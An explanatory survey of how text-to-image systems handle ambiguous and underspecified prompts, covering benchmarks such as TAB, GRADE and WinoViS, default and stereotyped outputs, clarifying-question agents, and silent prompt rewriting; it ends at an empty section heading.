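# Ambiguity and silent prompt rewriting in text-to-image generation

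## What does a short image prompt leave undecided?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Prompts are usually short. Someone who types "a family having breakfast" gets a finished scene with faces, food, furniture and morning light, but those four words specify very little of it. The other details come from patterns the model learned in training, from chance, from a further exchange with the user, or from a separate program that lengthens the prompt before the model receives it. How these details are filled in affects how closely the picture matches the user's intent, meaning what the user wants the image to show, including the parts they did not mention and may not have decided yet.

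### How a prompt becomes an image

Most of the models researchers have studied here work by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. *Draw and Tell* (Khan, Chen and Song, 2026) describes the procedure for two recent open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2 klein. A text encoder first converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and the program fills a compressed canvas with random numbers. A neural network takes the canvas and the prompt as input and predicts how every number on the canvas should change. The program makes a small change in that direction and feeds the result back into the network. After 28 such steps in the paper's set-up, the canvas holds an image, which a decoder expands into pixels.

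The network learns to do this from captioned pictures. In training, it receives a caption and the blend (1 − s)x₀ + sε, where x₀ is a training picture, ε is pure noise and s is a number between 0 and 1. It has to predict the difference ε − x₀, which is the direction from the picture towards the noise. Generation follows that direction backwards, from s = 1 to s = 0. The prompt influences every step but doesn't fully specify the picture. Early on, when the image is nearly all noise, many pictures would fit the words, and the prediction relies on what pictures with similar captions usually looked like. The same prompt can therefore produce a different family at a different table when the starting noise changes.

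An image generator cannot leave a detail blank. An image 1,024 pixels wide and high contains about three million colour values, and the generator has to set all of them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt that fixed every object, shadow and texture might have to grow to the scale of the pixels. A good prompt needs to state only what matters, and people go wrong mainly by leaving out something that does.

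For the family at breakfast, the omissions include:

- the people: how many there are, their ages, sex and skin colour, what they are wearing, whether they look happy;
- the food, which could be cereal, rice and fish, or flatbread and beans;
- the place, from a farmhouse kitchen to a hotel balcony, with its furniture, crockery and light;
- the camera: its height, distance and lens, and whether anyone faces it;
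- the style, which might be a photograph, a cartoon, an oil painting or a woodcut.

Some of these gaps matter more than others, and which ones matter most depends on what the picture is for. Pranav M R and colleagues, from whom the breakfast example comes, imagine that the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue. The wood of the table then probably matters more than the food on it, but nothing in the prompt indicates this.

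### Why a picture cannot stay as vague as a sentence

*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) treats a text and a picture as incomplete accounts of the same scene that leave out different things. A sentence can mention a family without saying how many children there are, but a picture of the family has to show a specific number. A sentence can also easily say that the family is on holiday or that the grandmother owns the house, which a picture may be unable to convey.

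Short prompts leave out details that people rarely think to mention, such as that the figures in a scene are clothed or where the light comes from. They also leave out objects that the scene requires. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of "a monkey cutting a cake", which requires a cutting tool but doesn't specify one. Many other details depend on culture. Breakfast differs between countries, and a picture of "a man counting money in a car" needs particular banknotes and a steering wheel on one side or the other.

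An image can leave some details vague. It can blur the background, turn a figure's back to the viewer or show people as stick figures, and so avoid choosing a face. Hutchinson and colleagues call this strategy "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". Models sometimes do something similar without being asked. Khan and colleagues mention half-hidden cups and flowers of no definite colour as ways a generated image can leave details open. But the strategy is of limited use, because a customer who asks for a family at breakfast seldom wants stick figures, and blurring an image can't leave open whether "cricket" means the insect or the game.

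There is some direct evidence that pictures make clear which reading of an ambiguous sentence is intended. *LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026) collected 700 sentences with two or three possible readings each, rewrote each reading as an unambiguous sentence, and generated a picture from it. Two people who saw the pictures and the candidate readings, but not the original sentences, picked the intended reading about 93% of the time.

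### Two readings, or one reading with gaps

A short image prompt can be ambiguous or underspecified. "A picture of cricket" is ambiguous because it has two distinct readings, and a picture of the insect is wrong for someone who wanted the game. "A family having breakfast" is underspecified because it has only one reading but an enormous number of pictures satisfy it. As a rough test, a prompt is ambiguous if two fair paraphrases of it describe different situations, and underspecified if one paraphrase will do but could always take another adjective.

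Writers on the subject do not distinguish the two terms so strictly. Hutchinson and colleagues use "underspecification" for both. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Elephant Flying?*, use "ambiguity" for both, and count "doctor talking to a nurse" as ambiguous because it does not specify anyone's sex. Their title comes from the prompt "an elephant and a bird flying", one of many in their test collection, TAB. Most examples in the table below are theirs; the horse comes from Lee and colleagues and the robot from Hutchinson and colleagues.

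| What is unclear | Prompt | What the picture might show |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of a word | "a picture of cricket" | an insect, or a match |
| Attachment of a phrase | "the girl approaches the shelf with a green plate" | the girl carries the plate, or it stands on the shelf |
| Scope of an adjective | "the girl looks at the red butterfly and bird" | both are red, or only the butterfly |
| Scope of a verb | "a horse and a bird flying" | both fly, or only the bird |
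| Reference of a pronoun | "the girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is red" | a red bird, or a red butterfly |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | "the wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat" | the wolf eats both, or the wolf and the cat eat the rabbit |
| Identity of a person | "an image of a doctor" | a doctor of any sex, age or skin colour |
| Visual style | "a robot and its pet in a tree" | a photograph, a cartoon, a woodcut and so on |

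The items down to ellipsis are types of ambiguity. Identity and style are cases of underspecification, because "doctor" means the same thing whoever the doctor is. The two can be hard to tell apart. "A painting of a horse" looks like an instruction about style, but Hutchinson and colleagues note that it could also describe a scene with a framed painting in it. "Three people holding a large book" could mean one shared book or one each.

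Translation can add ambiguity that was not in the user's prompt. Many image systems first translate other languages into English, and the Russian word for a romantic meeting, свидание, becomes "date", which is also a fruit and a day on the calendar. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 meanings chosen because their English translations have several senses. Half of the images from the model Playground 2.5 showed a sense the Russian user had not asked for.

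Separating ambiguity from underspecification is useful in practice because a system could draw every reading of an ambiguous prompt, which usually has two or three, but not every image that an underspecified prompt allows. Each attribute left open multiplies the number of possible images. If the breakfast prompt leaves only ten attributes open and each has only four possible values, there are more than a million combinations. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) gives this multiplication as the reason why no realistic set of images can cover everything a prompt allows, and why anyone measuring variety has to pick a few attributes and ignore the others.

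Mehrabi and colleagues resist using common sense to choose between readings of a prompt, and they seem right to. Sometimes every reading is sensible, and sometimes the user wants the odd one, because people use image generators partly to see things that do not exist. Elephants do not fly, for example, but a user who asks for an elephant and a bird flying may want both in the air.

### When the user has not decided

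Users often have not decided on the missing details, although they had in the cases so far. Someone who wants a picture of a family at breakfast may have no view about the light in the room, and someone starting on a book cover may not know whether it should show people.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a classification of how AI systems handle what users want, separates these cases. An intent is "underconstrained" when the user has left something open, either deliberately or without thinking about it. It is "indeterminate" when no answer exists yet, even in the user's mind, and one takes shape during the interaction. The paper's example is a designer who starts without a fixed concept and moves sketches and images around a canvas to discover what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a proposal for training language models to help with creative work, points out that asking questions cannot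 uncover an intent that has not formed. It draws on research on design, where people come to understand what they need by looking at possible results.

Asking users questions can still be useful here. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a trial of a system that asks about visual options before generating an image. One participant said, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." It is hard to tell whether that person discovered an old preference or formed a new one on the spot. The difference may not matter much to them, but it matters to the system's design. The paper acknowledges that its method assumes users already have preferences, and that open-ended exploration may need a different approach.

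Researchers often test these systems by giving people a target image and seeing how closely they can match it, as Pranav M R and colleagues did with 76 participants. This makes success measurable, but it leaves out users who haven't decided what they want, because every participant has a correct answer to aim for.

### What a model does when left alone

When a short prompt leaves details open, an image model fills in most of them in much the same way each time. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) measured this on 12 models. They wrote six prompts for each of 100 everyday concepts, leaving the concept's attributes open, and generated 100 images per prompt. Half of the prompts set the object in a familiar place and half in an odd one, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. A vision-language model then answered questions about every image, such as what shape the cookie was.

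Their score is the entropy of the answers divided by its largest possible value:

H / log₂(n), where H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

with n the number of possible values and p(v) the share of images that show value v. A score of 0 means that every image has the same shape of cookie, and 1 means that all shapes are equally common. With only two shapes available, 98 round cookies and two square ones would score about 0.14. No model averaged above 0.64. In one model's output 98% of the cookies were round, and FLUX.1-dev, asked for "a princess at a children's party", kept drawing a white princess in a dress and tiara.

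A perfect score of 1 would be a strange goal, since most real cookies are round too. It is more telling that the larger models tended to produce less varied images. Rassin and colleagues trace much of the sameness to underspecified training captions. If pictures labelled "cookie" mostly show round cookies and the captions never mention shape, the model learns to produce a round cookie when the prompt says only "cookie".

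Later training can narrow the range further. Developers often tune image models on human ratings, and *DiverseGRPO* (2025) explains how this can make outputs alike. The usual method rewards each image separately. If a prompt allows several types of picture, the model at equilibrium produces only the type with the highest average reward, even if raters liked the others almost as well. A user who asked for a picture of breakfast would get whichever type of breakfast scored best with the raters. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, also report surprisingly little variation when they sample repeatedly from one prompt in SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell.

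Newer models do not always produce less varied images. Albuquerque and colleagues had people compare sets of images from five models, and the newer ones, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, were rated at least as varied as the rest. This only ranks the models against each other, so all five could still be rather uniform. In the same study, raters judged which of two groups of four images was more varied, on test cases with known answers. They were right 30% of the time when they were not told which attribute to look at, and 82.5% of the time when they were. Users may well miss a default they are not looking for.

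*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls these unrequested choices "attribute hallucination" and gives the example of a wedding cake that always comes out tall, tiered and white. The name is not ideal, because a cake in a picture has to have some colour, so adding one cannot be the fault. The complaint is that the colour may be the same every time.

Defaults are more troubling in images of people, where they can follow stereotypes. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, on prompts that do not state a relevant attribute. When asked for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four drew a white couple. On a scale from 0 (no stereotype) to 5, every model averaged above 3. These prompts are not typical, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 candidates and kept the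 1,831 for which an open model, Qwen-Image, already leaned towards the stereotype. Before that selection, about a third of the candidates leaned that way.

Dai and colleagues also found that the two open models, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, did not always draw a detail even when the prompt specified it. This result is harder to attribute to selection. Where its default was strongest, Qwen-Image followed 97% of explicit requests that agreed with the stereotype and 54% of those that contradicted it. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every image sampled. Stable Diffusion 3 showed a similar gap. The researchers did not run this part of the test on the OpenAI and Google models.

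OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often drew both senses of an ambiguous word in the same image. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, wrote 17 prompts around words with two senses and generated 12 images from each. About 80% of the images showed both senses. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced the animal and the wooden bat in 11 of 12 images, and "a fan at a hot sports event" produced a supporter and a cooling fan in all 12. A human reader may hesitate between the senses of "bat" but does not see both at once. Properties also leaked from one object to another. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish every time, while "a fish and an ingot" never did.

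Those prompts were designed to make DALL-E 2 draw both senses of a word. Most of the words had one sense that it drew by default, so the researchers added context that suggested the other. Without that context, only "bass" and "date" produced both senses in one image. Writing "fruit bat" instead of "bat" removed the problem. Drawing on earlier work, Kaskov and colleagues suggest one explanation, that the text encoder stores an ambiguous word as a sum of its senses, so both appear in the image unless the context cancels one.

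Newer open models show two senses of a word in one image much less often, at least when the prompt is a bare word. Kaskov and colleagues gave 171 single-word prompts to 11 of these models, generated 50 images per word and model, and had crowd workers label which senses appeared. About 95% of the images showed no doubling. The doubling rate was 0.7% for "cricket", but 57.4% for "diamond" and 59.5% for "heel", though any picture of a foot in a high-heeled shoe shows two kinds of heel. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 80% from 2022, because bare words are easier than traps. Both studies did test "date" alone, which doubled in 7 of DALL-E 2's 12 images and in 6.9% of the later ones. But 44% of the later images showed none of the listed senses, so the lower rate isn't clearly an improvement. The study didn't include GPT Image or Nano Banana, so it doesn't show how the most familiar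 products behave.

Abstract words can also cause problems. "Fairness" has no standard picture, and given only that prompt, the models that Khan and colleagues started from could write out the word or draw a malformed object.

### What a system can do about it

The simplest response is to guess, which the model does on its own. Guessing is quick and has no downside for a user who has no opinion about the table. If the guess is bad, the user can edit the prompt and try again, provided they can work out which words were missing.

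A system can instead offer several images and let the user choose. Hutchinson and colleagues call this "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", and consider it more workable than vague pictures because it can handle a word with separate meanings, such as "bat". Rerunning the same prompt with new noise may not give enough variety, because the resulting images tend to be similar. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a system that varies the wording by writing 25 longer versions of the prompt. It selects four, generates four images from each, and continues from the version whose images the user prefers. This particularly suits undecided users, who may find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it.

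The system can ask the user what they meant. Mehrabi and colleagues had a language model either ask a clarifying question, such as whether the elephant is flying, or describe several possible scenes for the user to choose from. An answer settles that point, but asking takes the user's time, which is wasted on minor details such as the cutlery.

The remaining responses have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. "A family having breakfast" might become "a mother, a father and two young children eating pancakes at a sunlit oak table, eye-level photograph". Some image models also draw better from long prompts like this because of how they were trained. The language model now guesses the details the user left out, instead of the image model, and writes its guesses in a sentence that a person could read.

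If the system shows the user the rewritten prompt, the user can delete the pancakes from it. If it rewrites silently, the user sees only the picture, which may be identical to the one produced by open rewriting. A user who wanted rice and fish but got pancakes then can't tell whether the image model drew them by default or was instructed to.

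## How has ambiguity in image prompts been tested?

Researchers need to know what a user meant to judge whether an image shows it. Most tests of ambiguous prompts therefore start with a list of possible readings. The researcher picks one as the user's intent, generates images from the prompt and counts how many show that reading. Asking the user which reading they want before generating images helps if it raises this count.

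### The TAB collection

The prompt about a flying elephant comes from the Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark (TAB), which Mehrabi and colleagues built from a collection called LAVA. Berzak and colleagues published LAVA in 2015 to study how pictures and videos can settle the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. It has 237 sentences with 498 readings, and its scenes use only three objects. Mehrabi and colleagues kept the 112 sentences that suited a still image and dropped the pictures and videos, since an image model would supply the pictures. They replaced people's names with "the girl" and "the boy" so that a viewer could tell the characters apart, and added 1,088 new prompts, bringing TAB to 1,200 prompts with 4,690 readings.

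| Type in TAB | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 74 | "the girl approaches the shelf with a green plate" |
| Verb phrase | 243 | "the girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake" |
| Conjunction | 127 | "the girl waves at the old man and woman" |
| Pronoun | 21 | "the girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is green" |
| Ellipsis | 45 | "the wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat" |
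| Identity of a person | 355 | "a person eating" |
| Complex, combined and other | 335 | "the police threatened the doctor with a gun" |

The last row contains wordier versions of simple prompts, prompts that combine a grammatical ambiguity with an unstated identity, and a few that fit no other row, such as "porcelain egg container", where either the egg or the container could be porcelain.

The identity and verb-phrase types make up half of TAB, so a system could handle pronouns badly with little effect on its overall score. TAB also has no category for words with several senses, such as "cricket". Mehrabi and colleagues leave such words to future work.

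### One prompt from start to finish

TAB's entry for "an elephant and a bird flying" has two readings, "the elephant is flying" and "the elephant is not flying", and also includes each as a yes/no question. The first reading is labeled "uncommonsensical" and the second "commonsensical". Mehrabi and colleagues offered these labels to anyone studying common sense in image models, but did not use them in their own experiments.

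Suppose the prompt is "An elephant and a bird flying" and the intended reading is the odd one, in which the elephant is flying too. A language model receives the prompt and writes a clarifying question, ideally "Is the elephant flying?" A person who has seen the intended reading answers yes, and the program adds "The elephant is flying." to the end of the prompt. The image model draws four pictures from the longer prompt and, for comparison, four from the original.

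A visual question answering (VQA) model, which answers questions about pictures, then receives each picture with TAB's question, "Is the elephant flying?" The score is the share of pictures for which the model answers yes, so three out of four gives 0.75.

When the person picks from a list of scenes instead of answering a question, the program adds the chosen description to the prompt in the same way.

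This score covers only the disputed point, so a picture with a flying elephant and no bird would pass. For the ordinary reading, the question is "Is the elephant not flying?", and a picture with no elephant might also get a yes.

### The first results

Mehrabi and colleagues used GPT-2 (117 million parameters), GPT-neo (2.7 billion) and OPT (350 million), which were small even in 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. They gave each model six worked examples, one for each main type of ambiguity. One paired "The boy sits next to the basket with a cat" with the question "Is the cat in the basket?"

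The researchers first compared the models' questions with the ones in TAB by counting shared words. GPT-neo did best overall, scoring 0.46 on BLEU, which measures matching runs of words, and 0.60 on the version of ROUGE used, which measures matching single words. Both scales run from 0 to 1. Its BLEU score was 0.75 for verb phrases but only 0.06 for prepositional phrases. A good question can use different words, so a person also judged whether GPT-neo's questions were usable. Across the ambiguity types, these judgements correlated more strongly with ROUGE (0.86) than with BLEU (0.55).

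The models were also inconsistent. Given "The ladybug sits next to the girl eating vegetable", one model generated the right question, whether the ladybug was eating the vegetable. When a giraffe replaced the ladybug, the same model turned the whole sentence into a question, which didn't resolve the ambiguity. For "An image of a biologist", it output an irrelevant question, "is the animal a mammal?"

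The person playing the user left such questions unanswered, and only answered questions led to new images, which left 812 clarified readings in the version with questions. The image results therefore show what happens after a useful question, but don't measure how often a system asks one. The person was also working from an assigned reading, so the experiment did not include undecided users.

The researchers tested OpenAI's DALL-E and DALL-E Mega, an open model inspired by it. Across all set-ups, they scored more than 15,000 images with ViLT, a visual question answering (VQA) model from 2021. Three crowd workers also checked each of 400 images by answering the same kind of question as ViLT. The workers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

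The correlation between the human scores and the ViLT scores was 0.83 for DALL-E Mega and 0.75 for OpenAI's DALL-E. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the automatic score can be used in place of human scores. That seems fair for comparing one condition with another, but ViLT's scores could be too high throughout, or wrong for many individual pictures, and still correlate well with the workers' scores.

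*Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of the study, names the procedure TIED, for Text-to-ImagE Disambiguation. It reports the same counts and correlations as the 2022 version, and adds an average improvement of over 11% in how often images matched the intended reading.

Some types of prompt did worse than the average. For prepositional phrases, human judges found that adding the answer made the images worse, which Mehrabi and colleagues attribute to the image models' general trouble with prepositions. Prompts with ellipsis also stayed difficult, and in the 2022 version the researchers noted that these images fell below the rate expected from chance. A picture of a wolf and a cat eating a rabbit needs three animals in the right roles, which the DALL-E models of the time could not manage.

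Clarifying a person's identity worked as expected. When the prompt continued "The florist is a female" or "The florist is an old man", the example images showed a florist who matched. Mehrabi and colleagues present this as a way to get more diverse images, but the diversity comes entirely from the users. Someone who doesn't care who the florist is and skips the question still gets the model's usual florist.

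### Adding the answer or replacing the sentence

TIED leaves the ambiguous sentence in the prompt and puts the clarification after it. In *CCG Diffusion*, Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a weakness because the image model still has to combine the two sentences correctly. They tested two open image models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer Sana, on TAB's 74 prepositional-phrase prompts and generated five images for each reading. They skipped TIED's questioning stage and added TAB's statement of the correct reading to the prompt, which is as good an answer as any user could give.

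In their own method, the user specifies which word the ambiguous phrase belongs to, and a grammar-based parser rewrites the prompt so that only this reading remains. "The boy looks at the girl with a telescope" becomes either "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at" or "With a telescope, the boy looks at the girl". While the image is forming, the method also pushes the telescope towards the side of the picture where its holder is.

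Two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, replaced ViLT as judges. The table gives the percentage of images for which each judge answered yes.

| Input to the image model | Stable Diffusion: GPT-6 / Qwen | Sana: GPT-6 / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | 63.0 / 55.3 | 64.1 / 60.7 |
| Ambiguous prompt plus correct reading | 70.0 / 60.0 | 70.9 / 67.7 |
| Unambiguous paraphrase, with guidance | 75.3 / 70.9 | 82.7 / 78.6 |

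Adding the correct reading helped here by about five to seven points, so the harm that Mehrabi and colleagues saw with prepositional phrases was probably specific to their image models or to a small sample, not a general effect of clarification. Replacing the sentence helped considerably more. On Sana, nearly all of the extra gain came from the new wording. Removing the paraphrase lowered the yes rate by 18 points, while removing the push towards one side lowered it by less than one point.

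Stable Diffusion gained less from the paraphrase than Sana did. Yamaki and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, represents word order poorly, whereas Sana encodes the prompt with a language model. The two paraphrases about the telescope contain almost the same words, so an encoder that is weak on word order has difficulty distinguishing them. A user of such a model could answer a clarifying question correctly and still not get the intended image.

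Mehrabi and colleagues had also tried paraphrasing and found only a very slight benefit. But they ran a general paraphrasing model over the prompt and the answer together, which didn't guarantee that the result would be unambiguous.

Yamaki and colleagues scored each image from the plain ambiguous prompt twice, once for each reading, and 63% of the answers were yes. If every picture showed exactly one reading, the rate would be 50%. The higher rate means that at least 26% of the pictures got a yes to both questions. (If b is the share with two yeses and n the share with none, the rate is (1 + b − n)/2, so b is at least 0.26.) Both the girl and the boy probably have a green bag in many of the pictures, although a lenient judge could also explain the result. Such a picture counts as a success for either reading, but it would not satisfy a user who wanted only the girl to have a green bag. A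 stricter test would require a yes to one question and a no to the other.

The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-6 Astra and Qwen agreed on 87.7% of individual decisions, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.72. But Qwen said yes four to ten percentage points less often on the same Stable Diffusion images, a difference about as large as the effect of adding the correct reading. Both judges ranked the paraphrase method first on both image models, which makes that ranking more reliable than any single percentage. Yamaki and colleagues compared the judges only with each other, not with people.

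Other evidence suggests that image-reading models can misjudge which interpretation a picture shows. Lee and colleagues tested such models on their LaViSA benchmark, which uses pictures from DALL-E 3, about half of them cartoons and the rest photorealistic. GPT-5.2 scored 83.4% on one of the benchmark's two accuracy measures and 67.1% on the other. GPT-6 Astra is newer and may do better, but the result is a reason to keep some people involved in scoring ambiguous images.

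The re-test used current judges, but its images came from Sana and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which are far from the strongest image models of 2026. It therefore doesn't show how often GPT Image or Nano Banana would draw the wrong person holding the telescope.

### Misread or badly drawn?

An image model can interpret a prompt correctly and still draw it badly. If the picture of the wolf, the cat and the rabbit is wrong, the model may have misinterpreted "Also the cat", or it may be unable to draw two animals eating a third. TAB gives both failures the same score, although asking the user what they meant can fix only the first.

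If the model also fails on an unambiguous sentence, such as "the wolf and the cat eat the rabbit", the trouble is probably not ambiguity. Sana's results on prepositional phrases give a rough estimate of how often this happens. GPT-6 Astra judged that about one image in six failed even with an unambiguous sentence and extra guidance. A clarifying question would not have prevented those failures.

Park, Janecek and colleagues (2024), in *Picturing Ambiguity*, tried to separate the two problems by looking inside the image model. Their benchmark, WinoViS, has 500 prompts with an unclear pronoun, such as "The ant could not carry the leaf because it was too weak". It follows the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of common sense for language models. Grammar allows "it" to be the ant or the leaf, but only the ant makes sense, so a system should be able to work out the answer without asking.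 GPT-4 wrote the prompts. The researchers kept only those that all of them could resolve, and removed any that were illogical or repetitive or whose two candidates would look alike.

As Stable Diffusion draws, each word of the prompt influences some parts of the canvas more than others. Software can add up this influence over the whole process and turn it into a heatmap for the word. Park and colleagues kept the strongest 10% of each heatmap and measured how far the region for "it" overlapped with the regions for "ant" and "leaf":

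overlap score = area shared by the two regions / area covered by either region

A score above 0.4 counted as a link. Since each region covers a tenth of the image, two regions score 0.4 when they share about 57% of their area. If "it" was linked to both candidates, only the link with the higher score counted.

Before this step, the researchers removed two kinds of image that could not be judged fairly. In some, the model had written words from the prompt into the picture, and the heatmaps highlighted those words. In others, the regions for the two candidates overlapped by more than 0.4, which meant that the model had not separated the ant from the leaf.

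Only 97 of Stable Diffusion 2.0's 500 images counted towards its precision score. Of the others, 160 contained writing, 71 had overlapping candidates, and 172 linked "it" to neither candidate. The model linked "it" to the correct candidate in 55 of the 97, which gives the reported precision of 56.7%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence that the model resolves pronouns at all.

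The larger SDXL did better at the drawing stage, with 425 usable images, but only one had a link that the researchers could score. In the rest, the heatmap for the pronoun was too spread out. Park and colleagues suggest that SDXL's handling of a larger context dilutes the pronoun's influence. The two thresholds may also not suit SDXL, because the researchers set them by inspecting images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Under either explanation, the result does not show that SDXL misunderstands pronouns.

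It is also unclear how much the heatmap should matter to users. Some WinoViS prompts depend on taste, speed or sound, which hardly show in a picture, so the image could look right whichever noun the model linked "it" to. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used on closed products.

Weak drawing ability may still explain some failed images. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of very hard prompts that is not about ambiguity, Google's Nano Banana Pro had a strict score of 23.9 and a relaxed score of 40.0, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 and 29.6. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5 rose to 33.0 and 48.9 with the same evaluator. So it could draw many of the pictures it had failed on once the text described them in a form it could use. Another rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference. It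 is therefore hard to tell why an image failed without testing other wordings of the prompt.

### Where a list of readings runs out

All of TAB's scores depend on a list of readings. The list can be complete for a single grammatical ambiguity, such as whether the girl or the shelf has the green plate, but it grows quickly in longer prompts. Yamaki and colleagues point out that the number of possible sentence structures grows combinatorially with the number of prepositional phrases. A verb with an object and one such phrase allows two structures, two phrases allow five, and three allow fourteen. Someone has to identify the many structures that would be silly or would look the same in a picture.

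A list of identity ambiguities cannot be complete, even for a very short prompt. For "An image of a doctor", TAB covers whether the doctor is male or female, young or old, and dark- or light-skinned. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out other aspects of identity, as well as combinations such as an old woman with dark skin. A high score on these prompts shows that an image model can follow a stated sex, age or skin colour, but not that the questions covered what the user cared about, which might have been whether the doctor uses a wheelchair or is in a hospital.

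Visual style has the same problem, and TAB has no category for it. A researcher could write "Is it a photograph?" and "Is it a woodcut?", but would need a very long list of questions to cover every style. More than one answer could also be yes, since a user may want a photograph that looks like a Dutch still life.

One alternative is to ask people to judge the results without a list. *MAR-MAER* (2026) describes a test with 200 abstract or ambiguous prompts, such as "freedom" and "the sound of silence". Ten people rated whether each image believably represented the prompt and whether five images for the same prompt differed meaningfully. This suits prompts with no right answer, but a believable image may still not be what the user wanted. For example, a bird over mountains can represent "freedom" but be useless to someone who had a prison gate in mind.

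*Visualizing Ambiguity* (2025) compares models' images with people's interpretations of ambiguous prompts, which it takes as the standard. This is a good way to find out whether a model's default interpretation is surprising, but it can't show whether a particular user got the right picture, because that user may have wanted a less common reading.

To test that, researchers have to specify the user's intent in much more detail than one sentence from a list provides. Pranav M R and colleagues give a complete description of the intended image to a simulated user, a language model that stands in for a person, so that it can answer questions nobody wrote in advance.

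## How can a system ask about content and style before it draws?

A system without a fixed list of readings has to work out what a request leaves open, decide which gap to ask about first, and put the answer into words that an image model can use. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, built three programs that do this, which they call agents, in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*. Each agent uses a language model to talk with the user and then write the prompt.

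### A graph of what is still open

The agents can lay out their guesses about the picture in a belief graph. To make one, a language model reads the prompt and lists the entities that the picture may contain, the attributes of each entity, and the relations between them. Some of these entities are things the user never mentioned, such as a table in a picture of a family having breakfast. The model gives each entity a probability of appearing. For each attribute and relation, it lists a few possible values and their probabilities. Every item also gets a score for how much it matters to the picture.

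With invented numbers, part of the graph for the breakfast might read:

- a table, 95% likely to appear, made of oak or pine (50% each);
- food, almost certain to appear, from an American, Japanese, Turkish or Mexican kitchen (25% each);
- the family's position, sitting at the table (80%) or standing around it (20%).

The program guesses all of this from one short phrase from the user. Its figure of 25% for a Japanese breakfast reflects what the language model learned in training about breakfasts in general, and is weak evidence of what this user wants.

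Users can also read and edit the graph. Someone who sees that the table will be oak or pine can change it to walnut without waiting for the system to ask.

### Choosing the question

The simplest of the three agents picks its question with a heuristic, or rule of thumb. It scores every open item as

importance × H

and asks about the item with the highest score. H is the same entropy that underlies Rassin and colleagues' variety score, but here it measures how unsure the language model is about what the user wants. Four equally likely cuisines have an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so two yes-or-no questions would be needed to settle on one. Two equally likely woods have an entropy of 1 bit.

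The table works through three cases, again with invented importance scores.

| Case | Cuisine | Table wood | Asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally important | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | cuisine |
| Picture for a furniture catalogue | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | wood |
| Model 85% sure of an American breakfast, 5% for each of the others | 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.42 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | wood |

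The agent handles the catalogue case correctly only if the importance scores are right, and to get them right it would first have to ask what the picture is for. That question has no obvious place in a graph of entities, attributes and relations, because a picture's purpose isn't a property of anything in the picture.

The last row is more worrying. When the language model assigns nearly all its probability to one food, the entropy is low and the agent asks about something else. A user who wanted rice and fish is then never asked about the food, although that user needed the question most. The rule works well when the model's probabilities match the real spread of what people want, but it misses defaults to which the model assigns too much probability.

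The score also depends on how finely the model divides the options. If it lists oak, pine, walnut and teak instead of two woods, the entropy doubles and so does the table's score, even though the user cares no more about the table. A stricter rule would estimate how much each answer would improve the final picture, which decision theorists call the value of information.

### From the answer to the prompt

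Suppose the agent asks about the food and the user answers "rice and fish". A language model merges the exchange with the original request into one new prompt, such as "a family having a breakfast of rice and grilled fish". It then rebuilds the graph from the merged prompt. New questions replace the one about cuisine, such as whether the family is using chopsticks and whether the table is low. The agent asks again, and when the conversation ends, the image model receives the latest merged prompt.

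Merging the answer into the original sentence is probably better than adding it afterward, given Yamaki and colleagues' results with paraphrases. But a language model can drop or change something each time it merges an answer, which would happen 15 times in a 15-turn exchange.

The same process can run without a user to answer the questions. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) describes a system that lists the unclear elements of a prompt, explains why each is unclear and writes a question about it, which either the user or a language model answers. When the language model answers, the questions only organise the system's guesses. This may still lead to a more coherent picture, but it gives the system no new information about what the user wants.

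### The agent without a graph

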